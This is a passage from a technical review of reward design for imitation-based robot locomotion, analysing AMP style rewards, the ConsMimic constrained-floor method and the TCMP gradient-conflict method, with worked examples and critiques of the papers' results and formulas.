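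Limping is more puzzling, because Menlo's developers adopted AMP to remove it, while other researchers report it as a result of AMP. *Trace and Pace* (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with 69 degrees of freedom to walk along given paths, and it limped, especially at low speed. The researchers suspected that the discriminator's 10-frame window was too short. A limp is a difference between one step and the next, so a discriminator that receives only part of a stride may be unable to detect it. In that case, a heavier style weight would only strengthen a reward that does not penalize the limp. The researchers kept the style reward and added a loss that compares the policy's actions with their mirror images.

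The fix in the G1 study was even narrower. Early in training, the researchers tilted gravity to help the robot, and it learned to hop with both feet off the ground, but only when commanded to walk slowly backwards. They added a penalty for hopping under that command and phased it out together with the tilt.

### Does a style reward make the other weights easier to set?

T-GMP claims that a style reward makes the other weights less critical. If this is right, designers could skip much of the tuning described here. The claim rests on the researchers' experience of using one list of reward terms for all their policies and reusing the same values between training runs with only small adjustments. The paper has no experiment that varies the weights with and without the style reward.

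The results are inconclusive. A baseline without the style reward crossed seven kinds of difficult terrain with success rates of 80% to 95%, so the hand-written weights worked tolerably well without a discriminator. The penalty for bad footholds clearly mattered. When the researchers removed it but kept the style reward, success on descending stairs fell from 94% to 86%.

*Synergistic Action and Style Priors for Learning Legged Locomotion* reports a sweep of the style weight on the four-legged A1, with the task weight set to 1 minus the style weight. The policy with both the action prior and a single style term was much less sensitive to the choice than baselines with style rewards like DeepMimic's. This supports the idea that motion data can make weights less critical, but the style reward may explain little of the difference, because the baselines lack the action prior, which does not depend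 on a reward weight. On the simulated humanoid, adding the style reward to the action prior brought no improvement.

The Cosmo experiments are the closest thing to a test on a real humanoid design, and their results are mixed. The task score stayed between 0.739 and 0.758 for task weights from 0.3 to 0.6, as the T-GMP researchers would expect, but the safety score fell by 0.13 when its weight was halved. Recordings of people contain nothing about keeping a costume's foot shells intact, so a style reward learned from them could hardly have compensated for the lower safety weight.

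## Keeping task performance above a set floor

A fixed weight determines how much task reward can be traded for style reward, but the designer learns only after training how much task performance was lost. With a constraint, the designer sets a minimum level of task performance before training, and the training program adjusts the weight to meet it. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich applied this idea to robots whose recordings do not suit their task, in a method they call ConsMimic.

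A policy's value is the return it earns on average. With $V^S$ for the style value and $V^G$ for the task value, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ V^S(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^G(\pi) \ge \alpha V^G_*$$

where $V^G_*$ is the best task value seen so far and $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The product $\alpha V^G_*$ is the floor. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the policy can lose up to a tenth of the best task value in exchange for better style.

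In the earlier example with three behaviours, the lunge has the best task reward, 0.95, so an $\alpha$ of 0.8 puts the floor at 0.76. This rules out standing, and the walk is selected because it has better style than the lunge. The same happens for any $\alpha$ between about 0.16 and 0.84, limits that depend only on the task rewards. When unsuitable recordings lowered the walk's style score, the range of weights that led to its selection shrank and then vanished, but the range for $\alpha$ stays the same as long as the walk still has better style than the lunge. A floor still has switch points, since at $\alpha = 0.9$ only the lunge meets it.

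### The Lagrange multiplier

PPO maximises a single number and has no way to handle a constraint directly. ConsMimic therefore uses a standard device from optimisation, the Lagrangian:

$$L = V^S(\pi) + \lambda\left(V^G(\pi) - \alpha V^G_*\right)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of falling short of the floor. Training alternates between two steps. The first changes the policy to raise $L$, and the second changes the multiplier to lower it:

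$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left[0,\ \lambda - \eta\left(V^G(\pi) - \alpha V^G_*\right)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. $\lambda$ grows while the policy is below the floor, because the inner bracket is negative, and shrinks towards zero when the policy is above it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty coefficient.

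At any moment the policy is still maximising a weighted sum, with weight $\lambda$ on the task and 1 on style, so some of the limits of weighted sums remain. Suppose the walk's style score is 0.20. Of the three behaviours, the walk would still be the best one that satisfies the constraint, but no value of $\lambda$ selects it, because standing has the highest total below $\lambda = 1.125$ and the lunge has the highest total above it. The multiplier $\lambda$ would rise while the character stood still and fall while it lunged. Whether real training behaves like this depends on how many usable gaits lie between standing and lunging.

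### Two critics and a changing share

AMP trains one critic to predict the return from the weighted sum of the task and style rewards, so its predictions would go out of date whenever the weights changed. ConsMimic trains separate critics on the task and style rewards, so changing $\lambda$ affects neither critic.

The program then normalises the two sets of advantages, usually by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, and mixes them:

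$$A = \sigma(\lambda)\,\tilde{A}^G + (1 - \sigma(\lambda))\,\tilde{A}^S$$

The tilde marks a normalised advantage, and $\sigma(\lambda) = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$ turns the multiplier into a share between 0 and 1. Wen and colleagues adopted this bounded form to keep PPO stable, though it is somewhat less mathematically exact.

Normalisation removes much of the gap between nominal and effective weight. If a library doubles the style reward, the style advantages and their standard deviation both double, so the mixture stays the same. But normalisation also amplifies noise. Once a robot follows its commands almost perfectly, the remaining differences in task advantage may be mostly due to chance, but the program still scales them up to the same spread as the style advantages.

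Training begins with a warm-up on the task reward alone, with $\sigma(\lambda)$ fixed at 1. When the policy has converged, its average task value becomes the first estimate of $V^G_*$. The program then adds the style reward and, at regular intervals, raises $V^G_*$ if the current policy has exceeded it, but never lowers it. If the recordings improve the robot's task performance, the floor also rises, because the policy must keep at least the fraction $\alpha$ of the new best value. The warm-up probably also helps prevent the policy from getting stuck standing still, because it can already walk when the style reward is added.

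### One update below the floor

Suppose the best task value so far is 60 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, so the floor is 54. The current policy has a task value of 50, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the step size is 0.05. All these numbers are invented. The update is

$$\lambda = 0.4 - 0.05 \times (50 - 54) = 0.6$$

and the task's share rises from 0.599 to 0.646. The effect on a single action can be decisive. If an action has a normalised task advantage of −0.6 and a style advantage of +1.0, then

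$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before:}\quad & 0.599 \times (-0.6) + 0.401 \times 1.0 \approx +0.04\\
\text{after:}\quad & 0.646 \times (-0.6) + 0.354 \times 1.0 \approx -0.03
\end{aligned}$$

ConsMimic computes the mixed advantages before it updates $\lambda$, so PPO makes this action slightly more likely on the current pass and would make it less likely on the next one.

If the shortfall of 4 lasted for ten such updates, $\lambda$ would reach 2.4 and the task's share 0.92. If the policy then recovered to 56, which is 2 above the floor, $\lambda$ would fall by only 0.1 per update and take 24 updates to return to zero. During those updates, the task would have a larger share than necessary.

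Stooke and colleagues observed this lag in constrained reinforcement learning generally. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it peaks just as the policy gets back to the limit, and the two can keep oscillating throughout training. They damped the oscillation by making the multiplier also depend on the current violation's size and rate of change. ConsMimic uses only the basic update. Wen and colleagues do not report how $\lambda$ changed during training, so it is unclear whether their policies oscillated or what final balance they reached.

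### Six tasks on three robots

The experiments used a Franka robot arm, the four-legged ANYmal-D and the humanoid GR1. In most experiments, the recordings differed from the task in an obvious way.

| Task | What the robot has to do | What the recordings show | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka-Reach | Move its hand efficiently to a target | A wave-shaped path | 0.9 |
| Anymal-Forward | Move forwards or backwards at up to 3 m/s | Mostly forward trotting | 0.7 |
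| Anymal-Lateral | Move sideways at up to 2 m/s | Mostly forward trotting | 0.7 |
| GR1-Flat | Move forwards at 0.5 to 2 m/s | Movement on flat ground | 0.9 |
| GR1-Stair | The same, on steps 5 to 27 cm high | Movement on flat ground | 0.9 |
| GR1-Stepstone | The same, across gaps of 10 to 20 cm | Movement on flat ground | 0.9 |

The style reward measures the distance from the demonstrated path for the arm and comes from AMP's discriminator for the legged robots. Wen and colleagues trained five seeds of each method and compared ConsMimic with a task-only policy and with fixed style shares of 0.2 and 0.5.

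They also computed an imitation score, which compares the robot's motion with the recordings after stretching or compressing the two in time so they line up. A score of 1 means the aligned motions are identical. Unlike the style rewards in the original AMP experiments, this score does not come from a discriminator, so it applies the same standard to every policy.

On GR1, the policy with a style share of 0.5 imitated the recordings well but failed on the stairs and the stepping stones. The task-only policy kept its task performance on all three terrains but consistently scored lower on imitation. ConsMimic's task reward was close to that of the task-only policy. Across the six tasks, ConsMimic imitated better than every baseline that could do the task, and only the policy with the 0.5 share imitated more closely. On their project page, Wen and colleagues describe the style of the policy with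 the smaller fixed share as poor.

The failure on stairs is to be expected when the data is misaligned. GR1's policy receives 173 measurements of terrain height, but its discriminator receives only the motion of the body, joints and feet. The discriminator therefore scores a foot raised 27 centimetres to clear a step as a badly executed stride.

Four of the tracking rewards in the comparison were far below the rest, at 0.52, 0.39, 0.51 and 0.32. They probably all belong to the baseline with the 0.5 share, which Wen and colleagues single out as struggling to learn the tasks. ConsMimic had a task reward of 0.78 on the arm.

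The comparison includes no fixed shares between 0.2 and 0.5, and a share of 0.3 or 0.35 might have matched ConsMimic on some of these tasks. ConsMimic's advantage would then be finding a workable balance without a separate search for each task, which is useful but a smaller claim than outperforming fixed weights.

The imitation scores on rough ground also need caution. A robot that climbs stairs properly has to depart from flat-ground recordings, so a perfect score there would be a bad sign. The formula also adds up the distances over all the steps of a motion without dividing by the number of steps. A robot that fell after two seconds would therefore have a smaller total than one that walked for ten, and so a higher score. The 0.5 share's high imitation score on stairs may be partly an artefact of this, unless all the motions had the same length.

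### Half a stride, repeated

The adversarial style reward also caused a form of mode collapse on the legged robots, in which some policies repeated only one segment of the walking cycle. Wen and colleagues say that the collapse is especially severe when the recordings do not fit the task, because the discriminator then becomes too strong to give useful feedback. They add that training the policy on mirrored experience does not prevent it, because the reward itself remains asymmetric.

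One method builds left-right symmetry into the style reward. The discriminator trains on every recorded and simulated movement together with its mirror image. The style reward for a movement is the average of the rewards for the original and mirrored versions, so a left step and the matching right step receive the same reward.

The researchers measured the result by comparing each policy's motion with its own mirror image, again on a scale with a maximum of 1.

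| GR1's terrain | With mirroring | Without mirroring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.814 ± 0.018 | 0.779 ± 0.021 | 0.035 |
| Stairs | 0.811 ± 0.020 | 0.741 ± 0.025 | 0.070 |
| Stepping stones | 0.722 ± 0.022 | 0.642 ± 0.030 | 0.080 |

If the spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, the gains on stairs and stones are nearly five standard errors, and the gain on flat ground is almost three. The improvement is therefore credible but moderate. The reward no longer favours one leg, but it is still computed separately for each short piece of movement and does not depend on whether the robot alternates legs.

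### Energy use on the real quadruped

Wen and colleagues ran the task-only and ConsMimic policies on a real ANYmal-D, commanding it to go forwards and then return at 2 metres per second. Over eight episodes of equal distance, mechanical work fell 14.5%, from 1,337 joules with the task-only policy to 1,143 with ConsMimic. The average time a foot spent in the air per step rose from 0.28 to 0.37 seconds.

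The energy figures have standard deviations of 515 and 450 joules. With eight episodes per policy, the difference of 194 joules has a standard error of about 240, so it could easily be due to chance. If each episode with one policy had a close counterpart with the other, a paired comparison might be more precise, but the paper does not report one. The change in foot timing is much more certain because its spreads are only 0.02 and 0.04 seconds. The recordings clearly altered the gait, but it is still unclear whether they made it more efficient.

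A small energy saving is plausible for ANYmal. Its task reward has 12 terms, including penalties on torque, joint acceleration and power, and these had presumably removed most of the wasted energy before any recordings were added. By contrast, the task-only A1 policy that vibrated its legs had no penalties in its reward.

### How firm the floor is

The floor is a fraction of the best value that training has found, and nobody knows how far that value is from the best possible. Wen and colleagues write that the constraint keeps task performance near-optimal, but it ensures this only if training has already found a near-optimal value. If the warm-up in the three-behaviour example had ended at standing, with a task reward of 0.15, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 would put the floor at 0.135. Standing would satisfy this floor and also earn an excellent style reward.

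The floor also applies to average task reward, so a policy that follows nine commands out of ten perfectly can meet a floor of 0.9 even if it earns nothing on the tenth. On stairs, the tenth command might make the humanoid fall.

The loss that a percentage floor allows depends on where the designer sets the zero of the task reward. With a best value of 60, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 allows a loss of 6. Adding 0.4 to the reward at every step raises all values by 40 if the discount factor is 0.99 and episodes do not end early. Behaviours keep the same ranking, but the best value is now 100 and the allowed loss is 10. A negative best value causes a bigger problem, because the floor is then higher than the best value. For example, a best value of −10 gives a floor of −9. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that an earlier method with the same kind of floor assumes a positive value. GR1's reward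 includes a large penalty for ending an episode early, so a poor policy could have a negative task value, though a successful warm-up makes this unlikely.

Noise can also push the floor up. The program estimates task values from a limited number of simulated episodes and keeps the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. Suppose the true value stays at 60 and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 1,000 independent estimates would be about 66.5 on average, so the floor at $\alpha = 0.9$ would be 59.8, leaving almost no room for style. The effect may be much smaller in practice, because averaging over many simulated robots reduces the noise and successive estimates are not independent.

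With slightly more noise, the floor would rise above anything the robot can achieve. Wen and colleagues argue that the constraint stays feasible because $V^G_*$ reflects performance that training has reached, but that holds for true values, not noisy estimates. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, warn that infeasible constraints can make training unstable. Their remedy steers the policy towards the closest feasible version of the problem, though they illustrate it only on a toy driving example. In ConsMimic, an unreachable floor would make $\lambda$ grow without limit and the task's share approach 1. The robot would gradually lose its style but keep doing its task, which is safer than the reverse.

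*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for training a set of policies to do one task in different ways. One policy trains on the task reward alone throughout, and its current estimated value sets the floor for the others. Because that estimate can fall as well as rise, a lucky estimate doesn't raise the floor permanently. The method does require training an additional policy.

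### A task share of at least one half

The equations in the ConsMimic paper restrict $\lambda$ to zero or above. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the task's share of the mixed advantage is always at least one half. This does not match the Lagrangian, in which $\lambda = 0$ means the task is safely above the floor and only style counts.

The mismatch comes from the sigmoid. The ratio of the task's share to the style share is

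$$\frac{\sigma(\lambda)}{1-\sigma(\lambda)} = e^{\lambda}$$

so $e^\lambda$ plays the part of the multiplier, and $e^\lambda$ is positive for any $\lambda$, including negative ones. Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, whose bounded multiplier Wen and colleagues follow, apply the sigmoid to a number that can be negative. The task's share can then fall towards zero once the policy has met its constraints.

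If the ConsMimic code follows the printed equations, a policy well above its floor may never use up the spare task performance, and lowering $\alpha$ further would change nothing. The limit could also be useful. Without it, in the three-behaviour example with the walk's original style score, the multiplier would keep falling while the character walked, until standing became the better option. Ignoring normalisation, a share of one half stops the fall while walking is still the better option.

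### Choosing alpha

ConsMimic still requires the designer to choose a number, $\alpha$, in place of a weight. Wen and colleagues used 0.9 for the arm and the humanoid but 0.7 for the quadruped, without explaining the difference. An $\alpha$ value is easier to interpret than a weight. If the task reward consisted only of the speed term $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$ and the best policy tracked speed perfectly, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 would allow a constant error of 0.16 metres per second and 0.7 would allow 0.30. Real task rewards contain many other terms, which makes this conversion less exact.

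The test of $\alpha$ covers only the arm. At 1.0 the arm ignored the demonstration. At 0.9 it kept some of the wave while still performing well, and at 0.8 it fully adopted the demonstrated path and still met the constraint. The whole change happened between 0.8 and 1.0, so a designer who picked $\alpha$ carelessly could still miss the compromise between task and style. The arm also can't fall over, and its style reward uses no discriminator, so the test is weak evidence of how $\alpha$ would behave on GR1.

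DOMiNO provides better evidence that a floor is easier to adjust than a weight. Zahavy and colleagues varied both on a simulated two-legged walker whose task was to stand, and they rewarded diversity instead of style. As they changed the fixed weight, the results jumped from great diversity and poor task performance to little diversity and good task performance. With a floor, the results changed smoothly as $\alpha$ changed. The researchers also warn against reusing a good multiplier as a fixed weight, because the multiplier has to keep adjusting as the policy changes, and a fixed weight does not in general solve the constrained problem.

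A single floor also applies to the task reward as a whole. GR1's task reward has 17 terms, from speed tracking to penalties on torque, foot sliding and torso tilt. A policy could follow its commands less accurately and still meet the floor by using less torque, which may not be what the designer wanted. Cheng and colleagues gave each group of rewards its own floor when they trained a small four-legged robot to reach targets among boxes. A designer can then be strict about reaching the target and moving safely but lenient about posture, though each group needs its own $\alpha$.

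Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ConsMimic does not separate the useful features of a recording from the harmful ones. On stairs, the arm swing in a flat-ground recording may help the robot balance, while the low foot height makes it trip. The multiplier scales the style reward for both together, so when the robot starts to trip, it loses some of the arm swing too. Wen and colleagues suggest that later methods could learn to weight individual features.

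## Eight humanoid tasks with increasingly unsuitable motion data

ConsMimic sets a floor on a policy's average task performance. Zheng and colleagues, whose theorem about fixed weights is overstated, try to protect the task at every update instead. Their method, Task-Centric Motion Priors (TCMP), keeps AMP's discriminator but calculates the task's share of each update from the gradients of the task and style returns, so nobody has to choose a weight. They compared TCMP with AMP and a task-only policy on eight tasks for a simulated Unitree G1.

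In three of the tasks, the robot follows commanded velocities: in one it walks naturally, in another it moves like a dog, and in the third it walks on its knees. In the navigation task, it has to reach a randomly chosen position and heading. One punching task rewards successful hits, and the other, called "AMP-only", has no explicit goal. The two tracking tasks reward the robot for following a reference motion, and the one marked "PHC" gets harder during training. Most training runs lasted 3,000 iterations, or about 295 million time steps.

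| Task return | Task only | AMP, middle strength | AMP, full strength | TCMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural walking | 293 ± 13 | 218 ± 6 | 122 ± 18 | 320 ± 5 |
| Dog-like movement | 360 ± 8 | 305 ± 7 | 57 ± 22 | 375 ± 9 |
| Navigation | 8.7 ± 0.5 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | −54 ± 16 | 11.8 ± 0.1 |
| Tracking | 34 ± 3 | 22 ± 2 | −28 ± 9 | 33 ± 3 |
| Punching (hit task) | 23.1 ± 0.5 | 10.8 ± 0.4 | −62 ± 3 | 20.9 ± 0.4 |
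| Punching (AMP-only) | 18.7 ± 1.0 | 4.5 ± 1.1 | −20 ± 9 | 17.1 ± 2.1 |
| Tracking (PHC) | 32 ± 2 | 20 ± 3 | −18 ± 6 | 31 ± 2 |
| Knee walking | 282 ± 31 | 268 ± 4 | 91 ± 13 | 320 ± 5 |

AMP at the middle strength had a lower task return than the task-only policy on every task, and at full strength its return was far lower still. TCMP stayed within about 10% of the task-only return or exceeded it. The paper averages over several seeds but does not give their number. TCMP's results for natural walking and knee walking are identical, including the spread, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

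The paper refers to an appendix for the weights behind "middle" and "full", but the only style coefficient listed there is 0.5, among TCMP's own settings. "Full" might mean that style was the only reward, in which case the column would show what happens without a task reward rather than a trade-off between the two. Without the weights, nobody can reproduce the AMP baselines or compare them with the settings of other systems.

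A smaller style weight might also have done nearly as well as TCMP. The main comparison includes no style weights between the task-only policy and AMP at the middle strength, and on most tasks the return drops a lot between those two.

### Four tasks on which TCMP beat the task-only policy

TCMP had a higher task return than the task-only policies on natural walking, dog-like movement, knee walking and navigation, so the task-only policies had not learned the best possible behaviour on those tasks. The recordings probably helped TCMP find movements that the task-only policies never found.

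*APC-RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit outside humanoid control. Its agents received demonstrations for one of four goals and then had to reach the others. An agent that could bypass the unsuitable demonstrations learned better than one starting from scratch, while less flexible methods became much less sample-efficient or failed entirely.

Zheng and colleagues also classify imitation as "critical" or "auxiliary" for each task, where critical means the robot cannot complete the task without it. They call it critical for both punching tasks and both tracking tasks, but the task-only policy had the highest return on exactly these four. TCMP's gains all came on the tasks where they call imitation auxiliary.

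The "task-only" policies had some guidance on how to move, because 14 of the paper's 18 reward terms are penalties, including ones for torque, jerky actions and collisions. The speed term doesn't penalize a robot for exceeding the commanded speed, so a high return on the velocity tasks is weaker evidence of accurate control than it would be under AMP's original formula.

### Smoothness and style scores

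A smoothness score closer to zero is better, and a higher style score means that the discriminator judged the movement closer to the recordings.

| Task | Smoothness, task only | Smoothness, AMP middle | Smoothness, AMP full | Smoothness, TCMP | Style, AMP middle | Style, AMP full | Style, TCMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural walking | −0.79 | −1.01 | −4.87 | −0.21 | 108 | 120 | 108 |
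| Dog-like movement | −0.75 | −1.53 | −12.86 | −0.14 | 88 | 121 | 76 |
| Navigation | −0.040 | −0.018 | −3.0 | −0.001 | 143 | 120 | 138 |
| Tracking | −0.021 | −0.083 | −2.91 | −0.022 | 137 | 133 | 122 |
| Punching (hit task) | −0.003 | −0.68 | −6.39 | −0.003 | 150 | 146 | 129 |
| Punching (AMP-only) | −0.004 | −0.97 | −2.52 | −0.001 | 128 | 123 | 124 |
| Tracking (PHC) | −0.024 | −0.052 | −2.3 | −0.022 | 123 | 139 | 121 |
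| Knee walking | −0.81 | −1.75 | −5.74 | −0.39 | 98 | 133 | 96 |

Strengthening the style reward generally increased jitter, even though human movement is fairly smooth. AMP at full strength was by far the least smooth on every task, and at the middle strength it was smoother than the task-only policy only on navigation. Zheng and colleagues say that strong imitation often causes oscillation, which designers then suppress with heavier penalties on actions.

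On navigation, ordinary tracking and both punching tasks, AMP at full strength had a lower style score than at the middle strength, so more weight on style did not produce closer imitation. It was therefore worse on all three measures, although the gap in style is within the spread between runs on most of these tasks. AMP at full strength also converged fastest on seven of the eight tasks, so fast convergence did not indicate a good policy.

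TCMP matched the style score of middle-strength AMP on natural walking and scored 2% to 14% lower on the other tasks. This is the best evidence for the method, because TCMP had a much higher task return with little loss of style. However, the table has no style scores for the task-only policies, so it does not show how much style TCMP gained from the recordings.

The missing baseline matters because the style reward is always at least 0.5 per step. Scores above 100 must be totals over many steps, so even a policy that moves nothing like the recordings would collect a substantial total. The paper's claim that TCMP retains "non-zero style alignment" would then be true of any policy. The totals may also depend on how long the robot stays upright, and the paper does not mention scoring all the policies with the same discriminator.

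The paper's formula for training the discriminator is probably misprinted too. As written, it pushes scores towards 1 for the policy's motion and 0 for the recordings, so the style reward would favour unnatural movement. The table of settings instead lists +1 for the recordings and −1 for the policy's motion.

### A motionless dog and a lopsided knee walk

One of the two failures pictured in the paper is a robot trained with AMP that holds the dog-like posture but does not go anywhere. The paper does not state the AMP strength, but it was probably full strength, where the task return was 57, compared with 305 at the middle strength.

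If the picture comes from a full-strength run, the robot was probably not still. Full-strength AMP had a smoothness score of −12.86 on this task, the worst in the table, while a robot frozen in place would score close to zero. The robot may have been shaking on the spot. Its style score of 121 was far above the 88 of the policy that moved, so the discriminator seems to have scored the posture highly despite any shaking. This resembles the case of the AMP character that lay still in a mid-roll pose, although the G1's discriminator does receive joint velocities.

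The other failure comes from a task-only policy. Zheng and colleagues call its knee walk "biased" and describe task-only movement of this kind as physically implausible. The policy's task return was 282, only 12% below TCMP's, so a reader could not tell from the return alone how badly it moved.

Oddly, the robot walks on its knees even without a style reward. One penalty measures how far the body is from a target orientation, so the task may partly specify the posture. If so, the recordings matter less for this task than its name suggests.

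The paper also has pictures of TCMP policies on a real G1, but no measurements from hardware.

### Does the harm grow with misalignment?

According to Zheng and colleagues, ordinary AMP often loses more task return as the recordings fit the task less well. The next table shows this loss at the middle strength, relative to the task-only policy. Its last two columns give the alignment labels from two tables in the paper.

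| Task | Loss of task return | Label in the results table | Label in the task table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural walking | 26% | Aligned | Aligned |
| Dog-like movement | 15% | Aligned | Partial |
| Navigation | 34% | Mild | Partial |
| Tracking | 35% | Mild | Aligned |
| Punching (hit task) | 53% | Mild | Partial |
| Punching (AMP-only) | 76% | Severe | Severe |
| Tracking (PHC) | 38% | Severe | Aligned |
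| Knee walking | 5% | Severe | Severe |

The two tables label dog-like movement and both tracking tasks differently. PHC tracking, for example, is severely misaligned in one and aligned in the other. With the labels from the results table, the average loss is 20% for aligned tasks, 41% for mildly misaligned tasks and 39% for severely misaligned tasks. With the other labels, the averages are 33%, 34% and 40%. Neither set of labels shows a convincing trend between misalignment and loss.

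Knee walking is the clearest counterexample. Both tables list it as severely misaligned, but it lost only 5%, less than any other task, including natural walking. The severe group's high average comes mostly from AMP-only punching, which has no explicit task objective, so it is unclear what its task return measures or what its recordings are misaligned with.

Percentages are also a crude way to compare tasks whose rewards have different formulas and zero points. Comparing the points of return lost on the three velocity tasks is probably fairer. At the middle strength, natural walking lost 75 points, dog-like movement 55 and knee walking 14, which is the opposite of the predicted order. At full strength they lost 171, 303 and 191, so natural walking lost the least, as predicted, but dog-like movement lost more than knee walking.

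The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in their recordings, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of misalignment. A better test would keep one task and make its recordings less suitable in stages. The AMP heading experiments came closer by changing only the recordings, and unsuitable data did a lot of harm there. The G1 results support the narrower conclusion that too much imitation can ruin task performance even when the recordings fit the task.

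### When two gradients conflict

Zheng and colleagues explain the harm by gradient conflict. The gradient of a return is the list of its slopes with respect to every adjustable number in the policy network. It gives the direction in which a small change to those numbers raises the return fastest. Let $g^G$ be the gradient of the task return and $g^S$ that of the style return. If training changes the numbers by a small step of size $\eta$ in direction $h$, the task return changes by about $\eta\, g^G \cdot h$, where the dot is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add the results). The two returns conflict when

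$$g^G \cdot g^S < 0$$

because a small step along either gradient then lowers the other return.

Suppose a policy has only two adjustable numbers, with $g^G = (1, 0)$ and $g^S = (-1, 1)$. Raising the first number helps the task but hurts style, while raising the second helps style without affecting the task. The inner product of the gradients is −1, so they conflict.

A weighted sum can still increase the task return when the task and style rewards conflict. With weight $w$ on the task, the combined gradient is $(2w - 1,\ 1 - w)$, so the task return falls only if $w$ is below 0.5. At $w = 0.8$, it rises more slowly than it would without the style reward.

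A well-known remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. *One Policy, Many Styles*, which tests it for combining several style preferences, gives the formula

$$\tilde g_i = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j$$

for every pair with a negative inner product. In the example, the task gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the style gradient (0, 1), for a total of (0.5, 1.5). Both returns then rise.

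*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) notes that PCGrad gives its objectives equal priority. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) instead leaves task gradients unchanged and projects only the gradients of lower-priority terms, such as penalties, when they conflict with the task. In the example, this variant would keep (1, 0) for the task and add (0, 1) for style, giving (1, 1).

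### Five different updates in one paper

TCMP also sets out to give the task priority. At each update, according to the paper, it solves

$$\max_h\ g^S \cdot h \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^G \cdot h \ge 0 \ \text{ and }\ \lVert h\rVert \le c$$

where $c$ limits the length of the step. In words, it improves style as much as possible without lowering the task return. In the example, the answer is the direction (0, 1), which leaves the first number unchanged.

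The main text then gives a formula that supposedly solves this problem. With $m$ for the task's share of the update, the direction is $m\,g^G + (1-m)\,g^S$, where

$$m = \frac{g^S \cdot (g^S - g^G)}{\lVert g^G - g^S\rVert^2}$$

and values below 0 or above 1 become 0 or 1. For the example, $g^S - g^G = (-2, 1)$, so $m = 3/5 = 0.6$ and the direction is (0.2, 0.4). This is not the solution to the stated problem. It is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest vector that any weighted average of the two gradients can produce. Multi-objective optimisation has used it for years, and Zheng and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sener and Koltun that applies it to learning several tasks at once.

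The appendix derives a different formula, with $g^G \cdot (g^G - g^S)$ in the numerator. It gives $m = 0.4$ and the direction (−0.2, 0.6), which lowers the task return. The appendix formula always gives the task the share that the main text gives to style. The mistake is in the last step of the derivation. The line before it, $m\lVert g^G\rVert^2 + (1-m)\,g^G \cdot g^S = 0$, gives $m = 0.5$ in the example and the correct direction, (0, 1).

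The proofs contain two more versions. The proof that TCMP never lowers the task return uses the task gradient plus some multiple of the projected style gradient. This sum is (1, 1) if the multiple is 1. In another proof, TCMP follows the task gradient alone whenever the gradients conflict.

| Version of the update | Direction | Effect on task return | Effect on style return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated problem | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |
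| Formula in the main text | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Formula in the appendix | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Proof of no harm to the task | (1, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| Proof about constant conflict | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 |

The effects are inner products with the two gradients. Since the directions have different lengths, the signs matter more than the sizes.

The last row contradicts the formula it is meant to describe. Whenever two gradients conflict, the shortest combination includes some of both, but the proof gives the task gradient alone. In the example, the task gradient has length 1, while the combination (0.2, 0.4) has length 0.45.

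### What remains of the task's priority

The formula in the main text still gives a direction that never lowers the task return, as long as the step is small enough. It may therefore do much better than a large fixed style weight, which could explain some of TCMP's results.

But the formula gives the task no priority. The same guarantee applies to style, and swapping the two gradients would produce the same direction. When neither gradient's share is 0 or 1, both returns rise by exactly the same amount, as in the table.

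In the earlier example of a stride adjustment $x$, the task reward is $1 - x^2$ and the style reward is $1 - (x-1)^2$. If training starts at $x = 2$, both gradients point towards a smaller $x$, and the formula uses the style gradient because it is shorter. With small steps, training approaches $x = 1$ and stops there, with a perfect style reward and a task reward of 0. If it starts at $x = -1$, it stops at $x = 0$ with a perfect task reward. A real policy has far more parameters, so its gradients will rarely oppose each other this exactly, but the formula still gives the task no priority.

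Solving the stated problem correctly would not help here, since training that starts at $x = 2$ would still stop at $x = 1$. The constraint only prevents the task return from getting worse and does not require it to improve. If the gradients do not conflict, the solution follows the style gradient alone. An untrained robot could satisfy the constraint at every step without learning its task. ConsMimic avoids this by training on the task first and measuring later losses against the best value found.

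Of the five versions, only the one in the proof of no harm to the task always includes the whole task gradient, so it would take the stride to $x = 0$ from either starting point. The version in the proof about constant conflict uses the task gradient alone when the two gradients conflict, but mixes them when they agree, as they do at both starting points.

### What the task's share measures

Zheng and colleagues plot the task's share during training and interpret it as a measure of how well the recordings fit the task. The share stays close to zero when they fit and rises when they do not.

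Under the formula in the main text, though, the share depends heavily on the gradients' lengths. If the gradients are equally long, the share is 0.5 at any angle. If they are perpendicular, so that they neither help nor hinder each other, the share is 0.9 when the style gradient is three times as long as the task gradient and 0.1 when it is a third as long. A rising share could therefore mean that the discriminator has become sharper, or that the task gradient has shrunk because the robot has nearly mastered the task.

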